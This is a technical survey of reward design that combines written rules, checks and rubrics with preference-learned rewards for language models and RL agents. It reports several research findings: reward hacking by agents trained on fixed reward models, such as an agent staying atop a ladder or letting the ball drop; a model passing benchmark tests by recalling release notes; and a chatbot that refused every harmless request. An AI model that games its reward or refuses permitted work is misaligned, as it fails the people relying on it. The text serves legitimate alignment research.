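OpenAI made an early attempt to combine written rules with a preference-trained reward model. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely without refusing harmless ones. Human comparisons had proved unreliable for teaching this. For messages about self-harm, for example, some annotators preferred responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries.

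The rules are built from propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "expresses an inability to comply" or "criticises the user's request". A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Further features combine these probabilities, for instance into the chance that a response is an ideal refusal. The total reward is

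$$R_{total}(p,c) = R_{rm}(p,c) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where p is the prompt, c is the response, R_rm is a reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness, φ_i are the features and w_i their weights. There are about 20 features for each kind of desired response (a firm refusal, a gentle refusal with support, or a helpful answer). This is a residual reward model in reverse, with the preference-trained model fixed and a written part added.

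They also learn the weights from comparisons, but the rules, not people, rank the responses. They have a language model write four responses to each prompt, for example an ideal refusal, two with flaws such as a judgmental tone, and one with the forbidden content. A program then fits the weights with the margin loss that Alinejad and colleagues use for automata, here with a margin of 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 3 points to instructions for a crime and 1 point to a polite refusal. The refusal is 2 points behind when it should be at least 1 point ahead, so the loss is 3, and it falls to 0 once the rules put the refusal that far ahead. There are so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

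Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which version produced them.

| Reward used in training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Helpfulness and human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
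| Helpfulness comparisons plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The F1 score combines the first two columns and is high only if both are. The rules scored 1.3 points higher than the helpfulness model, little more than the standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The effect on safety is clearer with unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The share of responses without unsafe content was 69% with the helpfulness model, 96% with the rules and almost 100% with human safety data. Human data produced the safest model, and the rules are better only if refusing harmless requests counts as a failure comparable to producing unsafe content.

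For the human-data version, people rated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, or roughly 27,000 responses. For the rule-based version, researchers labelled 518 responses, judging every proposition for each one, and used the labels to improve the grader's instructions. Both versions also needed the much larger set of helpfulness comparisons. When Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 responses, the resulting model did slightly worse than the rule-based one on both safety and refusals, but different people had labelled the two sets.

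The first model trained on the human data refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among their low-rated responses, so the reward model never properly learned that refusing them was bad. This happened even though safety data made up just 1% of its training data. The researchers replaced some responses with refusals by hand and trained again. A written rule against refusing harmless requests lowers the reward whenever the model breaks it, so its effect doesn't depend on the balance of examples.

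Neither part of the reward was enough by itself. With only the rules on safety-related prompts, the model refused slightly more harmless requests than with both parts. Adding the rules to a flawed reward model trained on human safety data reduced refusals of harmless requests by 16 percentage points.

### Adding checks to a preference score

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, add up a preference score and several checks of correctness:

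$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{RM}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

A language model selects A_x, the set of checks that apply to the prompt x. Peng and colleagues built two checks and set λ and all the weights to 1. Even with equal weights, a check that ranges from 0 to 1 will hardly matter next to a preference score that varies by 10.

The first check tests whether a response follows instructions such as "use at most 100 words". A language model extracts these instructions from the prompt and writes a short Python script to check each one. The score is the share of scripts that pass. The second check tests factual accuracy. A language model finds where two responses disagree, gathers evidence from its own memory or a search engine, and decides which response is right. Checking only the disagreements takes much less work than checking every claim.

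The researchers tested the sum on pairs of responses for which one is known to be better. The preference model alone picked the better response 56.5% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. The sum picked it 72.5% of the time with GPT-4o mini running the checks. In the hard part of one benchmark, the preference model was right in 35% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, and adding the checks raised this to 60%. With a smaller model running the checks, the average over the three benchmarks was 63.2%.

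Part of this gain could come from consulting a second model. To test this, Peng and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to score the responses directly, without scripts or evidence, and added that score to the preference score in place of the checks. Accuracy on the three benchmarks was then 55%, 59% and 59%, compared with 73%, 68% and 76% with the full checks. They didn't test the checks without the preference score, so the experiment shows how much the checks add to preferences but not how much preferences add to the checks.

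They also used the scores to choose pairs for DPO, sampling eight responses to each prompt and pairing the highest-scored with the lowest. Before this training, the language model answered 54.8% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Training on pairs chosen using the preference model alone lowered this to 51.6%, while pairs chosen using the sum raised it to 55.3%. On a test of following exact instructions, the model scored 43.3% before training, 52.7% with the preference model alone and 58.2% with the sum.

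### Keeping preference scores within limits

In a plain sum, a high enough preference score can outweigh a failed check. Tao and colleagues prevent this with a method called HERO. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of responses, and a checker sorts them into passes and fails. The program then rescales the reward model's scores separately within each group:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\, s & \text{if the response fails} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta\, s & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

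Here s runs from 0 for the lowest score in the group to 1 for the highest, and α and β are constants the designer chooses (this β is unrelated to the one in DPO). Suppose two responses pass with scores of 2 and 6, and two fail with scores of 1 and 5. With α = β = 0.1, the passes receive 0.9 and 1.1 and the fails −0.1 and 0.1, so the failed response with a score of 5 still receives far less than the passing one with a score of 2.

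As long as α + β is below 1, no failed response can score higher than a passing one. Positive weights in signal temporal logic give the same guarantee. But the formula doesn't enforce this limit on α + β. The paper permits α = β = 1, in which case a failed response can score 1 while a passing one scores 0.

The reward model is most useful when all the responses fail or all pass. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response's reward with the average of its group. If eight responses all receive 0, none differs from the average and the language model learns nothing from that prompt. HERO still gives the most promising failure a higher reward than the others. Spreading out the scores of failed responses helped more than doing the same for passing ones.

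Tao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three sets of 2,000 maths problems. The table shows its average test scores. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 on easily checked tests and 47.1 on the others.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
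| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

Combining the two signals beat using the better one alone by 1.7 to 9.2 points, and by 2.0 to 5.6 points with a second, weaker model. The gains were smallest when training on problems that are hard to check, where the checker rejects many correct answers. HERO groups those answers with the failures, so it can give them a reward of at most α. Training on such problems with the checker alone made the model slightly worse on easily checked tests.

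HERO also multiplies the rewards for a prompt by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the reward model's scores for the responses vary more. Without this factor, the score on one of the hard-to-check tests fell from 73.2 to 69.4. The checker alone reached 61.0, so most of the gain comes from the rescaling rather than this factor.

GRPO usually divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. This would cancel a factor common to the whole group, so the program has to apply the factor after the division. The division would also enlarge the small differences in a group where every response fails, whatever the value of α, and the reward model would then determine the whole update for that prompt.

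The reward model in these experiments scores mathematical answers, and Tao and colleagues note that most such models learn from problems with checkable answers. In mathematics, both the strict signal and the graded one estimate whether an answer is correct. The results therefore support this way of combining the two signals, but provide less evidence about human taste.

### Rubrics scored by another model

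Medical advice seldom has one right answer that a program can match. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each prompt its own rubric, a checklist of 7 to 20 criteria such as a diagnosis that the response must mention or an error it must avoid. A language model writes the rubric from a reference answer, and another judges the response. In the explicit version, the reward is

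$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

The weights in a rubric with one essential criterion, two important ones, one optional one and one pitfall add up to 3.6. The essential criterion is only one term in the weighted sum, so a response that misses only that criterion still scores 2.6/3.6, or 0.72. A response that meets it and avoids the pitfall, but misses everything else, scores 0.53. The implicit version, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10, produced better results overall.

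Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and compared rubrics with a judge that scores responses without one. The implicit version did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% better on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains. In a separate experiment on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the trained models scored as follows:

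| Basis of the judge's score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the gain seems to come from the reference answers, since the judge did almost as well with a reference answer and no rubric as with a rubric written without a reference answer. All the baselines are scores from a model acting as judge, so the study doesn't measure what a rubric adds to a reward model trained on preferences. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that uses automatic checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions, and reports that using both did better than using either alone.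 That approach divides the prompts between the two signals instead of applying both to the same response.

The formula for a rubric resembles a specification, but a model judges whether each criterion holds. A program that compares two numbers applies a rule anyone can read and gives the same result every time, whereas a model's judgment is a prediction whose accuracy depends on the model. Mu and colleagues' largest grader agreed with the researchers on 94% of the propositions, a smaller one on 75%, and the smallest on 44%. In several systems, a language model prepares what a program then checks.

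| Method | What it checks | What a language model does | What gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Traffic rules | Rewrites the instructions in fixed terms | Model checker |
| Tao and colleagues | Final answers in mathematics | Nothing | Rule-based program |
| Peng and colleagues, constraints | Length, format, keywords | Extracts constraints and writes scripts | Python interpreter |
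| Peng and colleagues, facts | Disputed claims | Gathers evidence and decides | Language model |
| Mu and colleagues | Apologies, refusals, tone | Judges each proposition | Language model |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Rubric criteria | Writes the rubric and judges the response | Language model |

If a language model misreads "at most 100 words" as "at least 100 words", its script will apply the wrong rule with perfect consistency.

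### Tests that reject correct programs

Human experts write faulty checks too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A language model must change the code so that it passes the project's tests, which the model can't see. In 2024, three software experts reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem.

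They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems, or 82 of the 138:

- In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that the task never mentioned. One test imports a function called get_annotation, a name that appears only in the project's own solution. A correct solution with a different name fails at once.
- In 26 problems, the tests were too wide and covered features that the task didn't ask for. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
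- The other 7 had various other faults.

OpenAI describes the 59.4% of audited problems it found faulty as having tests that reject correct solutions, although its detailed count also includes problems with faulty task descriptions. The 138 audited problems weren't a random sample, since they were selected based on a model's failures, which are more common when tests are unfair. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full set, but the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems.

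SWE-bench Verified uses unit tests to evaluate models rather than train them, but unit tests also serve as training rewards. If a test were too narrow and required a particular function name, every correct solution with a different name would receive 0, however many times the model tried. Under HERO's rule, a reward model that gave such a solution a high score could raise its reward only to α. Simply adding the two rewards would let the reward model outweigh the faulty test, but it would also let it outweigh sound tests.

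A model can also pass a faulty test for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an edit_only parameter that the task doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1, which it could have learned from the published release notes. If such a test served as a reward, training would favour remembering the original code over solving the problem.

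OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to the news aggregator NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited that one as well and found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, including tests that were again too strict.

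## Human effort and errors under specification, preferences and both

Writing and checking a specification takes work, but papers that report how much human effort a method saves usually count preference labels and leave this work out. Checking can also miss errors. Three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and a later audit still found 82 with serious faults.

### When a specification saves time

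Suppose a method that uses only preferences needs N labels, and each label takes a person t seconds. A method with a specification needs fewer labels, M, but someone has to write the specification, which takes time S, and repair it when the agent misbehaves, which takes time R:

$$E_{preferences} = Nt, \qquad E_{both} = S + Mt + R$$

The specification saves time only if S + R is less than (N − M)t. At an assumed 10 seconds per label, going from 5,000 labels to 500 saves 12.5 hours. If the engineer spends two working days, or about 16 hours, on the delivery robot's formula, collecting the other 4,500 labels would have been quicker.

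Ten seconds per label is a cautious estimate for short clips. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used 1.7-second clips and converted labels into working time at 750 per hour, or 4.8 seconds each. At that rate, the same reduction saves 6 hours, and the difference of 975 comparisons between MORAL and the 2017 method amounts to 78 minutes.

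When runs are long, effort on the specification is more worthwhile. If someone needs a minute to compare two pandemic policies, the 6,241 labels in one round of reward repair take 104 hours. Spending two weeks on a better reward would save time if it made one round unnecessary.

A formula can also be reused. Karagulle and colleagues, for example, used the same traffic rules for all eight participants in their driving study. If a formula takes 20 hours to write and repair and saves 12.5 hours of labelling per robot, it saves time overall from the second robot onward. But an engineer's hour usually costs more than a labeller's. If it costs five times as much, the money saved on 12.5 hours of labelling pays for only 2.5 hours of engineering.

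Human labelling also requires people to return repeatedly during training, which the total hours of labelling don't show, whereas a program that evaluates a formula is available at any time. In the Atari experiments with human labels, the agent trained for 500 rounds of about half an hour each, and contractors labelled new clips about every six hours. The 6,800 labels of a full run took nine hours of work, but someone had to come back about 40 times over ten days.

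### How long it takes to write a reward

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning write a reward for a small grid world. The grid has food in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The agent's score is the number of time steps, out of 200, in which it isn't hungry. Participants had one hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four rewards, one each for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

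A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise matches the score exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added rewards or penalties for other states to speed up learning. Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and 53% submitted one that failed to describe the task. Of the submitted rewards, 83% worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

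The most common mistake was to rate how good each state is without considering how the ratings add up over a run. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. Each number looks reasonable as a rating, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink for the whole run, because the agent collects 0.3 on most steps there and would risk becoming thirsty on a trip to the food. Most participants (83%) described rating states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

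An hour was too short for more than half of the participants to write a correct reward, even with only four numbers to choose. Because the sessions had a fixed length, the study doesn't measure how long writing a correct reward takes. Most participants were students, and experienced engineers might do better. But real rewards have more terms, and each test of a new version can take hours of training instead of minutes. The repair time R may therefore be larger than the writing time S, especially if nobody tests the reward in the hardest arrangement until late.

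*Eureka* quotes the same paper's finding, from a survey of 24 practitioners, that 92% design rewards by trial and error. Comparable measurements for temporal logic formulas or automata are hard to find, so S and R remain guesses for most methods that depend on them.

### Saving labels without a specification

N in the effort formula should be the number of labels that the best method needs without a specification. Several methods have reduced that number since PEBBLE.

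*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the current reward model to label pairs of clips that nobody has labelled. It marks the clip with the higher predicted reward as preferred, and keeps this pseudo-label only if the model gives it a probability above 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. SURF also crops labelled clips slightly and assumes that the original label still holds. On a window-opening task, 400 scripted labels were enough for SURF to match an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500.

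If the same ratio held for a task with 5,000 labels, SURF would need 800. A specification that reduced the number to 500 would save 300 labels, or 50 minutes at 10 seconds each, compared with the 12.5 hours it would save if the task still needed all 5,000.

Later results make that ratio doubtful. In *STAR*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on six simulated tasks with 100 to 4,000 labels. SURF reached 43% of the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, and PEBBLE reached 53%. Pseudo-labels did harm in some of these tests, perhaps because they reinforce the reward model's current predictions, including wrong ones. Ibarz and colleagues had also tried learning from unlabelled clips in Atari games, but performance improved little and training became less stable.

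A reward model can also learn from unlabelled experience without guessing at preferences. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes REED, which first trains part of the reward network to represent how the environment changes from one step to the next, using every recorded step, labelled or not. A final layer then learns the reward from the labelled pairs. With 50 labels, which a person could give in four minutes, REED reached 83% of true-reward performance on a four-legged walking task and 66% on a two-legged one, compared with 38% and 21% without it.

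*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports that REED matches PEBBLE's performance with a tenth of the labels. The gains were smaller on robot-arm tasks, where the surroundings change more slowly, and complex tasks still needed many labels.

Another approach is to predict the person's later answers from the earlier ones. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fit a simple regression to the first answers and use it in place of the person for some of the remaining questions. They report up to 30% fewer human inputs without a significant loss of reward. On a task with 5,000 labels, that would save up to two hours at 750 labels per hour.

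The "human" in that experiment is a program that grades its preference on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper describes the grade as a measure of how much better one clip is than the other, but the printed algorithm computes it from the winning clip's reward alone. If rewards range from 0 to 10, a clip that wins 9 to 8.9 gets a grade of 0.95, while one that wins 3 to 0 gets only 0.65. It is unclear how well the estimator would predict real people's grades.

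Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, train a reward model on comparisons from ten robot-arm tasks so that it can adapt to another task with a few new labels. With a twentieth of PEBBLE's labels, the robot solved almost all of six new tasks, though a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budget is still 2,500 labels. The labels for the ten earlier tasks came from written reward functions for those tasks, so the method moves the specification work to earlier tasks rather than avoiding it.

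People can also demonstrate a task. Ibarz and colleagues used about 84 minutes of expert play for the game Q\*bert. With these demonstrations, 1,133 scripted labels led to a better score than 6,800 labels without them. Counting the play and the time a person would need to give the labels, the total effort is 2.9 hours with demonstrations and 9.1 hours without. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

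STAR is the most recent of these methods and the hardest to beat with a specification. On three robot-arm tasks, its average performance equalled that of an agent trained on the true reward. It used 100 scripted labels for pressing a button, 100 for opening a window and 4,000 for sweeping an object into place. In its low-feedback runs, the residual model used 500 labels and a specified reward. No published experiment seems to compare the two methods directly, or to test whether a written reward still saves labels when the learner already uses STAR's techniques.

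### Label counts side by side

The table gives one figure for each method.

| Method | What someone supplied besides labels | Labels | Task and result | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | Nothing | 700 | Simulated robots, close to true-reward training | People |
| PEBBLE | Nothing | 2,500 | Window opening, matches true-reward training | Program |
| Park and colleagues | Nothing | 400 | Window opening, matches true-reward training | Program |
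| REED | Nothing | 50 | Four-legged walking, 83% of true-reward performance | Program |
| Bai and colleagues | Nothing | 100 | Simulated running, 96% of the best performance | Program |
| Cao, Wong and Lin | Nothing | Up to 30% fewer | Simulated locomotion, little loss of reward | Program |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Rewards for ten earlier tasks | A twentieth of PEBBLE's | Robot arm, almost all of six tasks solved | Program |
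| Ibarz and colleagues | Demonstrations | 1,133 | Q\*bert, better than 6,800 labels alone | Program |
| Alinejad and colleagues | Automaton | 0 | Grid worlds, often faster than numerical rewards | Automaton |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Task description in words | 1,000 | Robot arm, equals PEBBLE with 2,000 | Unclear |
| PRIOR | List of symbols | 40 | 8 × 8 grid, PEBBLE needed 96 | Program |
| Liu and Chen | Rough reward | 50,000 | Robot feeding, close to true-reward training | Program |
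| *Residual Reward Models* | Specified reward | 500 | Robot arm, at least 85% success | Program |
| Reward repair | Specified reward and reference policy | 722 | Tomato puzzle, better than all alternatives | Program |
| Weighted formula | Traffic rule in temporal logic | 35 per person | Stop sign, predicts 77% of new choices | People |
| MORAL | Reward and demonstrations | 25 | Grid world, balances two objectives | Program |
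| Mu and colleagues | Written rules | 518 responses | Chatbot refusals, little worse than with 27,000 ratings on safety | Researchers |

These numbers can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies count different kinds of labels. A label in the 2017 experiments is a choice between two clips of one or two seconds, while a label in the tomato puzzle compares whole runs. In Mu and colleagues' study, the researchers judged only 518 responses but answered many questions about each one. The standard of success also differs. In the window task, the robot trained with REED's 50 labels performed worse than one trained with 2,500. The 35 labels per driver were needed only to predict choices, not to train an agent.

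Most figures are also budgets that the researchers set in advance, such as the 50,000 labels for the feeding robot.

The fairest comparison in the table is between PEBBLE and SURF on the window-opening task, and neither uses a specification. None of the robot or game experiments clearly used human answers to measure how many labels a specification saves. The residual model's test with volunteers gave both methods the same 400 labels, so it measured performance at a fixed labeling effort.

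### When agents exploit a learned reward

Both specified rewards and rewards learned from preferences can reward the wrong behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues took the final reward models from their most successful runs and trained new agents from scratch on these fixed models, without collecting more labels. The new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising during training while the game score collapsed.

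The new agents found behaviour that the old agents never showed, so no label covered it. When people keep labelling, they see such behaviour soon after it appears and can mark it as worse. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with fixed reward models, although scores sometimes dropped temporarily in the other runs too.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same decline in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised a language model's responses against the smaller ones. When the language model wrote many responses and a program kept the one with the highest score, the true score followed the curve

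$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score rises until d = 5 and is back at its starting value at d = 10. Stopping early therefore helps, but someone needs fresh judgments to know where the peak is.

Bai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps pushing the two totals of a labelled pair apart. With only 100 labels, the network can fit every pair with large gaps and give extreme rewards to states that no label covers. STAR changes the target. Instead of requiring a probability of 1 for the preferred clip, it requires 1 − ε. The loss is then smallest when the gap is

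$$R(A) - R(B) = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.1, this is 2.2, and a larger gap increases the loss. STAR also keeps the agent close to actions for which its recorded experience supports a good estimate. Together, the two changes raised average performance across the six tasks to 94% of that achieved by training on the true reward, versus 70% for the best earlier method compared. These techniques limit how far an agent can exploit errors in the reward, but they can't supply preferences missing from the labels.

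### When people teach something other than the task

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that their contractors mislabelled 5 to 10% of pairs of clips. When they added errors at these rates to labels generated by a program, performance hardly dropped in most games, but it did in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards are rare in that game, so in most pairs neither clip is clearly better, and each informative label matters more.

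Random mistakes explained only part of the difference between human and scripted labels. The agent did better with human labels in only one game, Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, whether or not it scored. The reward model learned this preference, and the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, which the game itself doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive.

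Whether this last result counts as an error depends on what people wanted. The labels were misleading if the aim is a high game score, but if the contractors really disliked seeing the character die, the reward model learned their preference and the game score is the wrong measure. This question doesn't arise with a scripted teacher, because its labels depend only on the score.

A label also doesn't record how much better the preferred clip is. A clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 both beat a clip worth 10, and the two comparisons produce the same label. The reward model can learn the difference only through clips with intermediate values. In Seaquest, the agent learned to keep shooting enemies underwater instead of surfacing with the divers it had rescued, partly because the labels didn't show how much more the rescue was worth. An engineer who knows both values can write them in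 a line of code.

### A wrong assumption about how people choose

The Bradley-Terry formula, as most methods use it, assumes that people compare total rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that regret describes people's choices better. In an environment without randomness, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V(s_{start}) - \bigl[\text{total reward} + V(s_{end})\bigr]$$

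where V(s) is the highest total reward still available from state s.

One example compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape loses 1 point and a crash loses 100. The first clip has a total reward of 0 and the second has −1, so the first ranks higher by total reward. However, the first clip goes from a state worth 0 to one worth −100, so its regret is 100. The second starts in a state worth −1, loses 1 point and ends in a state worth 0, so its regret is 0. Most viewers would probably choose the second clip, which has the lower regret.

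Knox and colleagues also prove that the assumption affects what can be learned from labels, even an unlimited number of them. If people never make mistakes and judge by total reward, the labels show only the order of the clips, and several reward functions with different best policies can fit the same order. The cautious and risky policies illustrated this problem for automata. If people judge by regret, optimal behaviour always has zero regret and everything else has more, so the comparisons show which actions are best.

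In a grid world with human labels, the regret model predicted people's choices better and led to policies that agreed better with their interests. But it is harder to use, because V depends on the reward that is still being learned. The model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. A warehouse worker may know whether a robot passed someone politely but not whether it took the shortest of several routes.

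### Means treated as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this mismatch can turn out. A person who watches a short clip may prefer it because of what is likely to happen next. For example, a delivery robot that has just reached the shelf looks better than one still on its way, even though neither has delivered anything. A program that fits total reward to such labels will reward standing at the shelf as an end in itself, although it is only a means to a delivery.

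Their example has three states, which fit the delivery robot well. Suppose the robot earns 20 points for placing an item on the shelf. It then returns to the depot, where it stays for 100 steps on average before the next trip and earns 0 points per step. It loses 1 point for each step it stands in front of the shelf, because it blocks the aisle, and it has to pass through this state once on each trip. A robot that keeps delivering earns 19 points in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

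Now suppose the learned reward is correct everywhere except in front of the shelf, where it gives 1 point instead of −1. Delivering then earns 21 points in 102 steps, or 0.21 per step, while standing in front of the shelf earns 1 per step, so the agent stays there. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible, even though the learned reward is wrong by only 2 points in one state.

The example is sensitive to such a small error because the robot can't revisit the rewarding state often and can stay as long as it likes in a promising state that gives no reward itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, even a slight mixture of reward and expected future reward leads to the worst policy if the final reward is large enough and the wait for the next attempt is long enough. The proof covers only their three-state example.

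In the Atari experiments with Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward favoured the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent paced back and forth below a window with a suspect behind it.

The same fault occurs in written rewards. Marklund and colleagues cite a boat-racing agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course and circled through the same few without finishing the lap. Potential-based shaping avoids this fault for written rewards, but a reward model fitted to labels has no such protection. Marklund and colleagues note that the best policy stays the same if people judge by regret and the program learns their judgments exactly, but that earlier experiments with approximate versions gave poor results.

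### Comparing the two sources

Anyone who knows the notation can read a formula, find the one-metre threshold in it and propose a different number. A reward network has thousands of parameters, and changing how it treats one situation requires collecting more labels. But people can misjudge even a specification they can read. Many participants in Booth and colleagues' study didn't foresee what an agent would do with their rewards, although they could see all four numbers in them. Ibarz and colleagues checked their reward models by plotting learned rewards against game scores, which works only when a true reward is available.

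Preferences can cover wishes that nobody thought to write down, such as walking on both legs, but only for behaviour that appears in the clips often enough and lasts long enough to see. The Q\*bert contractors, for example, didn't reliably distinguish clips in which the agent covered one tile from clips in which it covered two. A specification covers even rare events if its author thought of them. If a robot meets a forklift once a month, a written rule would take effect at the first encounter, whereas people might never have labelled a clip with a forklift in it.

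Neither specified rewards nor rewards learned from preferences reliably keep working when the task or the training method changes. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions in their grid world with different settings of one learning algorithm. When they ranked the functions by how well the resulting agents did, the rankings hardly agreed between settings, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings. One reward function did more than seven times better when later rewards counted less. Across four different algorithms, most correlations were again close to zero. An engineer who has tuned a reward for one algorithm may therefore have to tune it again for another. The Atari agents trained on fixed reward models showed a similar weakness in learned rewards.

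Whether a recorded run satisfies a temporal logic formula doesn't depend on how the agent was trained, so the engineer can keep using the formula as a check after changing the training algorithm. The reward that a program derives from the formula may still work better with one algorithm than another.

Specifications and preferences can also come from different people. Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning could label game clips, while even trained people often get a reward function wrong. But labelling still takes some skill. The contractors who rewarded every hit in Pong were trying to help the agent learn, and they made the reward worse. Clear instructions reduce this problem, but writing them is a kind of specification work that label counts also leave out.

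A wrong formula gives the same wrong answer whenever the same situation occurs, so once someone notices the fault, it is easy to reproduce and correct. Errors in a reward model can appear late and without warning, because the agent keeps finding new behaviour. In both cases the agent's reward goes up and the training curve looks healthy, so only an independent check can reveal the fault. People can compare recent runs with older ones. If they prefer the older runs but the reward model scores the recent ones higher, training has probably gone too far. For the robot that stands in front of the shelf, a program that counts completed deliveries would be enough of a check.

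### Where to start

The main argument for starting with preferences alone is that many tasks now need few labels. A few hundred comparisons take less than half an hour, which is less time than Booth and colleagues' participants had to choose four reward values. The labels come from people who know what they want, and a mistake in a single label does limited damage. Starting with preferences also lets engineers see the agent behave before they commit to a reward. An engineer who watches people compare clips may learn that they care about speed near workers, and can then decide whether to add that to a specification. If the task is a one-off and short clips show what matters, the effort of writing a specification first is hard to justify.

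The case for specifying first is strongest when comparisons carry little information. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from preferences alone, however many labels they received, because early clips showed no useful behavior to prefer. Demonstrations solved this problem for Ibarz and colleagues, and a rough written reward can do the same for a robot arm that would otherwise never touch the object. Specifying first also makes sense for rare events, long runs that take minutes to compare, rules that many robots will share, and requirements that no one's preferences should override, such as stopping at a stop sign.

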